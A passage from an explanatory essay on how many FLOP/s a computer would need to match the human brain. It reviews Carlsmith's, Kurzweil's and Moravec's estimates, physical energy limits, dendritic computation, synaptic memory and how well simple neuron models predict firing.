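| Kurzweil, 2005, upper figure | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1,000 | About 10¹⁹ |

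Kurzweil's 1999 estimate is 2,000 times Carlsmith's low one only because it assumes a higher firing rate. Both use the same number of synapses and the same amount of computation per signal. In 2005 Kurzweil explained his rate by a "reset time" of five milliseconds. A connection that needs that long to recover can carry at most 200 signals a second, so he was estimating what the brain could do if every synapse constantly worked at its maximum rate. With 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, his calculation gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. At the growth rate he assumed, this correction would have moved the date he predicted for hardware to match the brain seven to ten years earlier.

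The upper figure, 10¹⁹, was for simulating a particular person's brain closely enough to reproduce their personality. Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per signal because inputs can interact in complicated ways on a neuron's dendrites. If he was right about that but wrong about the firing rate, the two changes roughly cancel, and the total is 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec's method doesn't require anyone to know what a synapse does, only how much computing a robot-vision program needs to match the retina. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, took each of the optic nerve's million or so fibres to report edges or movement in its own patch of the image. A program needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, and the retina processes about ten images a second:

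10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain

The estimate multiplies the retina's computing power by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times as large. But sources disagree about the retina's size. Moravec later gave its weight as 0.02 grams, while Sarpeshkar gives 0.4 grams, which would cut the factor to about 4,000. Anders Sandberg objected to using volume and preferred to compare numbers of neurons, which gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Comparing synapses gives 100,000 to a million. Depending on which factor is used, the same figure for the retina gives an estimate for the brain of anywhere from 10¹² to 10¹⁵.

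The retina also does more than Moravec accounted for. It anticipates where a moving object is going, adjusts to a wide range of light levels, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump. Researchers have since trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes that travel down the optic nerve, and these networks need much more computing than Moravec estimated. Carlsmith estimates that two of them would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a full retina, or 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a brain.

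He is wary of those figures, with good reason. One of the networks, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on salamander retinas in 2019, would use about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict the responses of 2,500 cells to black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. An image classifier can name the objects in larger colour pictures, at ten pictures a second, with about half that much computation. So the retina models are probably bigger than they need to be. They also have a harder task, since they must reproduce the spikes of individual cells, whereas Moravec only wanted to detect edges and movements.

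The remaining assumption is that the rest of the brain resembles the retina, which is clearly untrue in some ways. Signals in the retina run almost entirely in one direction, from the light-sensitive cells to the optic nerve, while the cortex has more connections and many more loops. The retina also probably changes less with experience, so scaling it up is likely to leave out some of the computation needed for learning. Both differences suggest that 10¹⁴ is too low. Moravec argued that it is too high, because vision matters so much to survival that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Several retina researchers told Carlsmith that they were somewhat sympathetic to scaling up, and one of them, Markus Meister, did not think the retina was especially simple compared with other circuits. The comparison is hard to take further because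 nobody knows what task most other circuits perform.

The same problem affects estimates from the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a network that classifies images, needs 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. To scale this up to a brain, Carlsmith had to guess how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much bigger the network would have to be to recognise things as well as people do. He calls these inputs "very made-up". His middle guesses, 1 per cent and 100 times bigger, give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and his other guesses widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

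### What the energy supply rules out

Landauer's principle, a result in physics, puts a minimum price on erasing information. A computer that erases one bit must release at least k × T × ln 2 of energy into its surroundings, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is 20 joules a second:

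20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits erased per second

In 2016, Sandberg used the same method with a lower figure for the minimum energy and got about 2 × 10²² bits a second. Either way, the brain can't erase more than roughly 10²² bits a second, and it might erase far fewer.

Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s requires knowing how many bits each FLOP erases. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least eight bits. A computer running at body temperature on the brain's 20 watts could therefore do at most about 10²¹ of them a second. If it used the multiplying circuits in current digital chips, which erase about 500 bits per operation, the limit would be about 10¹⁹. But the brain may not do anything like a FLOP. In theory, a machine can perform any computation while erasing hardly any bits, as long as it keeps enough information to run each step backwards.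 If the brain did that, matching it might take more FLOP/s than the limit suggests.

Most, but not all, of the experts who discussed this with Carlsmith thought it very unlikely. The brain is extremely wasteful by Landauer's standard. One spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit, and even a single molecule of ATP releases about 36 times that minimum. The brain uses at most 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a second. If each useful operation takes at least one molecule, and one FLOP is enough to imitate it, about 10²⁰ FLOP/s would be enough. This argument seems better than the one from Landauer's principle and doesn't really need it, but it still depends on what counts as a useful operation.

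### The answer depends on the level of detail

Simulating the brain's physics can require far more than 10²² FLOP/s, because a computer may need many operations to calculate how a few molecules behave. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at a series of levels, from groups of neurons down to single molecules. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces three of these levels, with the earliest years in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected enough hardware, based on trends in supercomputers and in commodity computers.

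| What the emulation follows | FLOP/s | Supercomputer date | Commodity computer date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | – | – |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical behaviour within neurons | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemical contents of cells (the metabolome) | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | – | – |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | – | – |

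From the top row to the bottom, the computing requirement grows by a factor of 10^28, which adds a delay of about 84 years at Kurzweil's pace of about three years per factor of ten. Kurzweil's remark that a hundredfold error hardly matters is therefore true only if the right row has already been chosen. The calculation can't determine which row is right, because that depends on where the brain has scale separation, if it has any.

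At a workshop on brain emulation, an informal poll put the level of detail needed somewhere between individual spikes and the metabolome, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The attendees were hardly a random sample, and an emulation has to copy the brain's inner workings, which a machine that only performs the same tasks need not do. The figures are also rough. Carlsmith points out that Sandberg and Bostrom's 10¹⁸ for individual spikes doesn't fit the method behind their other estimates, which would give 10¹⁵ synapses × 10 FLOPs × 1,000 time steps, or 10¹⁹. Either figure exceeds his own upper estimate of 10¹⁷, largely because they count operations at every time step and he counts them only for spikes.

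### Why agreement between the estimates proves little

Carlsmith found nine published estimates, from Merkle's in 1989 to one by the physicist Max Tegmark in 2017, that multiply a number of synapses by a firing rate and some unit of computation. Their totals run from 10¹² to 10¹⁷. The estimates differ mainly in the numbers each writer put into the same formula, so all nine are wrong if a spike at a synapse is the wrong thing to count. AI Impacts (2015) collected published estimates of the brain's computing power and warned that some do not look credible even on the surface.

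An AI Impacts calculation that Carlsmith describes also uses the formula of synapses multiplied by firing rate, though it starts from a measure of how well supercomputers move data. Engineers count how many links in a large random network a machine can follow each second. AI Impacts treated each synapse as a link and each spike crossing it as one step, which gave the brain 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps a second. Leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second, so the brain came out at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Because the step count comes from the same formula, the result is not independent support for Kurzweil's 10¹⁶.

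Carlsmith tests the counting method on the V100, a chip whose computing power is known. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s it actually performs. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computing power in the same way. Some recordings suggest that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons follows only about ten underlying variables, in which case a model might not need to track every cell. The count could also be too low if a synapse or a neuron does more than the formula allows.

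Moravec's method gives a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁵, which overlaps with the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ from counting. Because the two methods use different evidence, the overlap is somewhat more meaningful than if they shared the same evidence. But the ranges are so wide that some overlap would be likely even if one of the methods were badly wrong.

### Enough is different from equivalent

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of his findings, Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when the only bridge in the area is made of steel. An engineer might work out how many bricks could replace each piece of steel and conclude that 100,000 are enough. That doesn't establish the minimum, since a better design might need fewer. It also makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to.

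The number of FLOP/s equivalent to the brain depends on how closely a program has to copy the way the brain works. One program might copy every neuron, while another might keep only the division of labour between the brain's two halves and do everything else as efficiently as possible. Both could perform the same tasks but need very different numbers of FLOP/s, and neither number is a more correct figure for the brain than the other.

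Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer with the right software could match the brain's abilities using 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and he puts the chance that it would need more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. Both probabilities are his own judgements. The higher FLOP/s figure is a million times the lower, a gap that would take about 18 years to close at Kurzweil's rate of progress. Carlsmith finds the arguments for an estimate below the range 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s more persuasive than those for one above it, but adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

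He acknowledges that his way of gathering opinions probably favoured low estimates. He interviewed people who were willing to discuss the subject or whom other interviewees had recommended, and they may be more inclined to think that simple models of the brain are adequate. Neuroscientists also can't yet record all the inputs to a single neuron in a living brain, so nobody can fully check a simple model of a neuron against the real cell. The estimate of 10¹⁵ is a reasonable guess from weak evidence, and any date forecast from it should reflect that uncertainty.

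### Chips, memory and bandwidth

When Carlsmith wrote, a V100 reached a tenth of his central figure, while Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 400 times his figure. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and newer chips are faster. The company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, which together perform about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is 1,000 times the top of Carlsmith's main range, though still below the 10²¹ that he thinks is very probably enough. This comparison doesn't cover the computing needed to train a system.

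A computer that matches the brain in FLOP/s may not match it in memory. Moravec noticed that computers had nearly always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. His estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain fits this ratio if each of its 10¹⁴ synapses stores one byte, and he took this as support for the estimate. The ratio doesn't hold for AI chips. A V100 performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s but has only about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes of memory, so storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. It would take 1,250 to 12,500 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each.

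Chips do better than the brain at moving data. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated that the brain sends 10⁹ bytes a second over long distances and 10¹¹ between nearby neurons. Carlsmith compares these figures with those for the V100, which exchanges 3 × 10¹¹ bytes a second with other chips and 10¹² with its own memory. Christiano suggested that if a V100 communicates more than the brain, it may well match the brain at computation too, which would put the brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. But by the same comparison, a V100 has thousands of times too little memory, and once thousands of chips have to share the work, moving data between them becomes a separate problem.

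When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of the human brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store all the synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

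## What does counting synaptic events leave out about neurons?

Most of a neuron's inputs arrive on its dendrites, and a signal can change a lot on its way to the cell body. The low end of the usual estimate, which is based on counting synaptic events, leaves out these changes because it treats the neuron as a single point where inputs add up.

### Dendrites do more than add

The 2026 review *Local processors* explains that neuroscientists used to think of dendrites as passive cables, in which inputs faded as they travelled and the cell summed whatever got through. Researchers have since found that inputs arriving close together can produce a voltage much larger than their sum, called a dendritic spike. One cause is the NMDA receptor, which sits at many excitatory synapses. Magnesium ions block its channel until the surrounding voltage has risen, so the current that one synapse lets in depends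 on activity at neighbouring synapses.

In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel tested how well two much simpler networks could predict the output of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex. The first network treated the cell as a single point. It added up all the inputs and passed the total through one S-shaped function, which explained 82 per cent of the variance in the output. The second had two layers. It did the same calculation separately for each branch of the cell and then combined the results at the cell body, which explained 94 per cent.

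Gidon and colleagues (2020) found that some dendrites of human cortical neurons produce unusual calcium spikes, which are largest when the input only just reaches the threshold and shrink as the input grows. A dendrite like this can respond to input X or input Y alone but not to both together, an operation called exclusive-or (XOR). The recordings were one of the first two sets made from the dendrites of human cortical neurons, according to *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020).

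A point neuron can't compute XOR, which requires firing when either of two inputs is active but not when both are. If each input alone is enough to make the neuron fire, both together will also make it fire. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* recounts that the first artificial networks failed at XOR for this reason, and that researchers had to add a layer of units between input and output.

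Gidon's group recorded the calcium spikes in real cells but demonstrated the XOR operation in a model. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, a modelling study from 2026, found that the result also depends on when the inputs arrive. Even if living brains use the XOR operation, only about three point neurons are needed to reproduce it. But a human neuron may be able to perform more operations than a rat neuron. In simulations described in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a human cell could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell.

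What this adds to the computing bill depends on how often a program has to update the branches. Carlsmith gives the example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs, allowing one FLOP for each addition and ten for each non-linear step:

Point neuron: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs

Ten branches: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

A tree cannot have more such steps than it has inputs, so the amount of computation could rise at most about elevenfold. But both of these programs process every input at every time step, whereas the synapse count includes only the computation for spikes. If each of the 1,000 inputs fires once a second, the neuron receives an average of one spike per millisecond, which requires one FLOP. If a program also had to recompute 100 branches every millisecond, the total would rise at least a hundredfold.

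### One neuron as a deep network

The best-known evidence for a much higher figure is *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), by Beniaguev, Segev and London at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They took an existing simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, which included the cell's full branching shape and 12 kinds of ion channel. They fed random spikes to its synapses and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond from the same input.

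A network with a single hidden unit was enough to reproduce a simple point neuron, but the detailed cell needed seven layers with 128 channels each. This larger network explained 94.6 per cent of the variance in the voltage. It also scored 0.991 at telling moments with a spike from moments without one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A later version of the paper, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the depth as five to eight layers.

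Most of the difficulty in imitating the cell came from its NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it, even though the dendrites kept their shape and their other channels. A single branch with nine NMDA synapses needed only four hidden units, so the hard part was imitating a whole tree of such branches at once.

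Carlsmith worked out what the seven-layer network costs to run. Each unit looks at 35 time steps of its inputs, and there are 1,278 inputs to the first layer:

First layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond

Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

That is roughly 10⁷ operations per millisecond, or 10¹⁰ per second, per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 10²¹ operations per second. Counting each multiplication and addition separately doubles this to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's main range.

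This is a poor estimate of what the brain requires. The multiplication assumes that every neuron needs as much computation as a large cortical cell, although most of the brain's neurons are the sparsely connected granule cells of the cerebellum. The same method gives about 3 × 10²⁰ for the cortex's 16 billion neurons alone. Beniaguev and colleagues also call the size of their network an upper bound, because their training may have missed a smaller one. They released their data so that others could look for it.

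Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, designed a smaller network with parts that resemble a neuron's. It has a set of internal variables that decay at different speeds, like traces of recent input, and a small network that determines how new input changes them. It matched the same simulated cell with about 50,000 adjustable parameters, where the original network had needed about 10 million. When the researchers had each branch add up its own inputs first, 8,104 parameters were enough.

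Both kinds of network use each parameter about once per millisecond, so the computation should fall by roughly the same factor, from 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to about 2 × 10¹⁸ for the brain, or 3 × 10¹⁷ for the cortex alone. The cortex figure is only three times the top of Carlsmith's range. Better software reduced the computation by a factor of about 1,000 in three years. Hardware would have taken nine years to improve that much at the rate Kurzweil assumed.

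| Model of how a neuron fires | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's two-equation spiking neuron | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the main ion currents at a single point | 10¹⁷ |
| Spieler and colleagues, 8,104 parameters (rough conversion) | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, seven-layer network | 2 × 10²¹ |
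| The detailed simulation that both groups imitated (very rough) | 10²⁴ |

The smaller network is still more complex than a point neuron. It needed 10 to 20 internal variables, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the non-linear step that combines the branches. So the finding that dendrites do something complicated still holds, though imitating them takes far less computation than it first seemed to.

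Imitating a neuron is also different from doing its job. Forecasters need supercomputers to predict hurricanes, as Carlsmith points out, but that doesn't mean a hurricane could do whatever a supercomputer can. A program could recognise faces without reproducing the exact millisecond at which each cell in a face-recognising brain fires. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the brain research centre where Beniaguev's group works, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 artificial ones, but adds that researchers don't yet know how much of this capacity the brain uses.

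Beniaguev's group suggested testing whether a real layer 5 neuron can be trained to do something a seven-layer network can do, such as sorting handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do far more computation than the synapse count implies. Carlsmith's adviser Paul Christiano was very sceptical that it would work. For now the evidence comes from a simulation, and several of Carlsmith's experts doubted that such simulations capture everything a real cell does, so imitating a neuron could take more computation than the table shows.

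### How much a synapse stores

The sum also depends on one number, the synaptic weight, describing each synapse well enough. Bartol and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, checked how precise this number needs to be, using electron microscope images of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. They looked for places where one axon made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had been exposed to the same activity on either side, so if activity sets their strength, they should be equally strong.

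The paired synapses were similar in size, which correlates with strength. From the small differences within pairs and the wide range of sizes across all synapses, the group estimated that a synapse can have about 26 distinguishable strengths, equivalent to about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26).

This is a minimum in one sense, because errors in measuring the synapses would make the pairs look less alike than they are. But the criterion for "distinguishable" is lenient, and a stricter one would give fewer levels. Carlsmith notes that at the noise level the group allowed, an ideal observer would correctly judge whether a signal was above or below a threshold only 69 per cent of the time.

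Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that the number varies. Bromer and colleagues reported in 2018 that synapses in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, had about 6.5 distinguishable sizes, or 2.7 bits. After they stimulated the inputs strongly enough to produce lasting changes, the number rose to 12.9, or 3.7 bits. In 2024, Samavat and colleagues studied the original region with a different statistical method and found 24 sizes, holding between 4.1 and 4.6 bits.

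These details don't make the brain's memory larger than forecasters have assumed. At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses hold about 60 to 600 terabytes. Moravec allowed more, at eight bits per synapse. Recording a synapse's connections takes more space than recording its strength. One estimate that Carlsmith cites uses 128 bits per synapse, with eight for its current state and the rest to identify the synapse and the neurons it connects.

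However, a synapse might store more information than its present size reveals. If a synapse changes easily, new memories soon overwrite old ones, but if it resists change, it can't store new ones. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed in 2016 that each synapse has several internal variables, some fast and some slow, that gradually pass changes from one to the next. In their model, the fast variables record new information, which the slow ones then preserve.

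Measurements of size alone would miss most of those variables. Carlsmith guesses that modelling them would take 2 to 30 times as much computation as using a single weight. When other researchers added 30 such variables per synapse to an artificial network, it ran only 1.5 to 2 times slower.

### Is some memory inside the cell?

The psychologist Randy Gallistel thinks that neuroscientists are wrong to look for memory in synapses. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), Gallistel and Adam Philip King note that animals remember quantities. A desert ant that wanders in search of food can walk straight home, so it must keep track of distance and direction. To use a quantity later, a computing device has to store it in a form it can read back and calculate with. Gallistel and King argue that a change in synaptic strength is badly suited to this, because many different experiences can produce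 the same change. Gallistel has since suggested that molecules inside the neuron, perhaps something like RNA, store the quantities.

The experiment that best fits this idea is in Johansson and colleagues' *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014). An animal can learn to blink just before a puff of air if a signal always comes a fixed time before the puff. As the animal learns, Purkinje cells in its cerebellum come to pause their firing at the right moment.

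The usual explanation was that other cells produce a changing pattern of activity after the signal, and the Purkinje cell learns which part of the pattern to respond to. Johansson's group ruled this out as far as they could by stimulating the cell's input fibres directly and uniformly in ferrets and blocking inhibition from neighbouring cells. The Purkinje cells still learned to pause after different delays, depending on the interval used in training.

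This is hard to explain by changes in synaptic strength alone, because nothing in the input indicated how much time had passed. It suggests that something inside the cell had learned an interval. A chain of chemical reactions that runs at an adjustable speed could do that, but it would be a timer, not a general memory for numbers.

Nobody has shown how a neuron would encode a quantity from experience in RNA, or how it would turn that quantity back into spikes quickly enough to guide behaviour. Artificial networks also weaken the argument that weights can't store usable quantities, because they learn to track times and positions with ordinary weights by spreading each quantity over many units.

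A timer in every cell would add very little to the estimate of the brain's memory. If each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons stored 100 numbers of four bytes each, they would take up 40 terabytes, less than the synaptic weights do. The estimate would need to rise a great deal only if neurons stored far more than that, in molecules they constantly read and rewrite. Eric Jonas, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much a neuron could store, so the amount could be large, but this isn't evidence that it is.

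### Signals that go around the synapse

Neurons also influence each other without ordinary synapses. They release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the fluid between cells, and gases such as nitric oxide that pass through cell membranes. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and norepinephrine also act beyond single synapses, and norepinephrine acts partly through astrocytes.

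About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters produce the rhythms that drive the muscles for grinding and filtering food. Eve Marder and others have studied this circuit for decades and know how its cells connect. Different neuromodulators make the same circuit produce different rhythms, because they change both the strength of its synapses and the way its cells fire. A wiring diagram therefore shows which rhythms are possible, but predicting which one the circuit will produce also requires knowing which neuromodulators are acting on it.

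The same circuit also provides evidence for simple models. Marder's group reproduced its rhythms with model neurons that have no dendrites, only the main ion currents at a single point. In 2004 Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of the circuit, with different synapse strengths and cell properties. Very different settings often gave almost the same rhythm. A model of the circuit can therefore get many details wrong and still produce almost the same rhythm. But Marder told Carlsmith that most models can't reproduce the real circuit's smooth transitions between rhythms.

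Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested more directly how well a wiring diagram predicts neurons' responses. *C. elegans* is a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons, whose connections biologists have mapped. The researchers used light to activate its neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses often differed from what a model based on the wiring predicted.

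Some of the mismatch is expected, because a wiring map doesn't fully show how strong a synapse is, or even whether it excites or inhibits. But in mutant worms that release far fewer neuropeptides, some signals disappeared, including signals between neurons with no direct connection. The measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, which is a problem for anyone who builds a model of the whole worm from its map.

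These findings are evidence against the idea that wiring and synaptic weights are enough. They have less effect on the FLOP/s estimate, because most of the chemicals act slowly. A neurotransmitter crosses a gap of about 20 nanometres, while a neuropeptide may drift for hundreds of micrometres and last for minutes. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide. Many of these signals also reach whole groups of cells, so a model can calculate each signal once for the group.

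Even a generous allowance is affordable. Suppose a program tracked the local level of 100 chemicals at every neuron, updating each of them ten times a second at a cost of ten FLOPs:

10¹¹ neurons × 100 chemicals × 10 updates × 10 FLOPs = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

These inputs are invented, but the result is in the middle of Carlsmith's range. The harder problem is finding out what each chemical does to each kind of cell. A model built without that knowledge would behave wrongly no matter how fast it ran.

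Gap junctions carry signals faster than chemical synapses do. They are channels that join two cells directly, so current flows from the cell with the higher voltage to the other. A program can calculate this current by multiplying the voltage difference by the junction's conductance, which takes a few FLOPs. Unlike a chemical synapse, a gap junction works all the time, so the program might have to repeat the calculation every millisecond. If the brain had one gap junction for every 100 of its 10¹⁴ chemical synapses, simulating them would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is more than the lowest estimates of the computation needed to simulate the whole brain, but negligible compared with the highest.

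Active neurons also create weak electric fields that affect their neighbours. In 2011, Anastassiou and colleagues found that such fields changed the voltage inside neurons in slices of rat cortex by less than half a millivolt, but this was enough to shift the timing of their spikes, especially when the field varied slowly. Many neurons contribute to the same field, so a model might again calculate it once for a whole neighbourhood. How much these shifts matter depends on whether the brain relies on exact spike timing.

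### Does the timing of spikes matter?

In the 1930s the British physiologist Edgar Adrian found that sensory neurons in frogs and eels fire faster when the stimulus is stronger. This is a rate code, in which the number of spikes over some period carries the information. A timing code also uses the gaps between spikes. Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code* compares two sequences, 010101 and 100011, where 1 stands for a spike. They mean the same thing in a rate code because each has three spikes, but they could mean different things in a timing code.

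The timing of spikes clearly matters in some neural systems. Barn owls locate sounds using spikes timed to within less than a millisecond, and salamander retinas encode visual patterns partly in the timing of their cells' spikes. Elsewhere, firing rates seem to be enough for some purposes. Brain implants that let paralysed people move a robotic arm have worked by counting spikes in windows of 20 to 100 milliseconds. But an implant only has to extract a rough intention to move, so this doesn't prove that the brain ignores finer timing.

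A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture. This is a common argument that neurons carry information in their firing rate, because if the number of spikes varies less than their timing, the number is the more reliable signal. But the experimenter controls only the picture, and the animal's attention, movements and recent experience also affect the neuron. Some of what looks like noise may therefore be a response to something nobody measured.

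When Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed one spike out of millions in a large simulated network, the network's whole pattern of firing was different within half a second. A real brain keeps working despite constant synaptic failures and stray spikes, so it can't depend on one exact sequence of spikes across the whole network. It could still depend on timing over shorter periods, or on many cells firing together.

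Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are sufficient in many contexts but not all. This affects how much computation a simulation needs. A program that only tracks rates might update each neuron every ten milliseconds or less often, while one that must get the timing of spikes right might need steps of a millisecond or a tenth of one. Some simulations of how groups of neurons synchronise have needed steps of a thousandth of a millisecond, which means 10,000 times as many updates as a rate model with ten-millisecond steps, though probably only a few circuits need such precision.

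The neuroscientist Steven Rose suspects that the brain also processes information through hormones, genes and other mechanisms above and below the level of spikes. If so, according to Scientific American, the brain's computing power might be many orders of magnitude greater than estimates based on spikes alone. Rose may be right that these processes matter, but that isn't enough to justify such a large multiplier. Genes and hormones mostly take minutes or longer to change what a cell does, so each change would have to involve an enormous amount of computation for them to contribute more than spikes do.

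### How well simple models do

Despite this complexity, fairly simple models often predict when neurons will fire. One that Carlsmith describes, with two equations and a threshold, reproduced 96 per cent of the spikes of a much more detailed simulation to within two milliseconds. In slices of brain tissue, models of this kind have predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, and 60 to 100 per cent in some inhibitory cells. But the experimenters injected current straight into the cell body, so the slice studies didn't test whether the models capture what dendrites do.

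A better test uses natural input. Song and colleagues recorded the spikes entering and leaving one area of the hippocampus while rats performed a memory task. Their model predicted the outgoing spikes from the incoming ones with about 95 per cent accuracy, without simulating any dendrites or ion channels.

Complicated biology can also carry out a simple operation. A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions appears to use the chemistry and electrical properties of its dendrites to do logarithms, addition and multiplication. A program that only had to warn of a collision could do the same arithmetic in a few steps, without simulating the ion channels.

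The broadest recent evidence is from Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*. Christopher Lynn, a physicist at Yale, took recordings of large groups of neurons and asked how well the activity of each cell follows from the activity of the others, taken one at a time. The model gives every other cell a weight, adds up the weights of those that are active, and converts the total into a probability of firing:

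P(fires) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

x is 1 for an active cell and 0 for a silent one, w is that cell's weight, b sets how readily the neuron fires with no input, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the output between 0 and 1. This is the same as a simple unit in an artificial network, which cannot compute operations like XOR on its inputs.

Lynn measured variability as uncertainty about whether the cell is active. In 1,485 neurons from a mouse's hippocampus, the model removed more than 90 per cent of this uncertainty for the typical cell, using about 214 other cells. In more than 11,000 neurons of the visual cortex, it removed 91 per cent using 108 cells. It also correctly predicted nearly all the patterns of activity among groups of three, four and five hippocampal cells, although it was not fitted to those patterns.

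Dehghani (2026) argues in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* that even when a simple point-neuron model succeeds at the scale of a recording, its success reveals little about what happens inside each cell. In one of his examples, three on-off variables depend on each other only as a group, so any two of them look unrelated. If an observer replaces two of them with a single variable that records whether they match, the relationship becomes an ordinary link between two variables. The complicated step now happens inside something the observer treats as a simple input.

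The same could easily happen in a recording. If a neuron and its neighbour both compute XOR in their dendrites, the activity of each perfectly predicts the other's, and Lynn's model would need just one weight. Lynn acknowledges that the weights may reflect shared influences and are not necessarily synapses. Results from the worm give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Researchers could record nearly all the neurons that might send a worm cell its input, yet the model removed only 62 per cent of the uncertainty. The worm has far fewer neurons, so a cell is less likely to have neighbours that duplicate its work.

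Lynn's result is still encouraging for anyone trying to reproduce what a large group of neurons does. If many cells duplicate each other's work, a program could do that work once. But that would be a different method from simulating each neuron, and someone would first have to find out what the group computes.

Noise also limits how much detail can matter. Ion channels open and close at random, which can shift a spike by milliseconds. A brain whose behaviour depended on the exact state of every molecule would behave erratically. So a model should be able to replace individual molecules with averages and random numbers, but it would still need to include any mechanism whose average effect matters. NMDA receptors are noisy too, yet removing them from Beniaguev's simulated neuron made it much easier for an artificial neural network to imitate.

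Carlsmith concludes that a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, is probably more than a machine needs to match the brain's abilities. He regards dendrites as the largest uncertainty in how much compute firing decisions require. His sample of successful models may be biased, because researchers publish models that work and study circuits they can easily reach, such as those near the senses and muscles.

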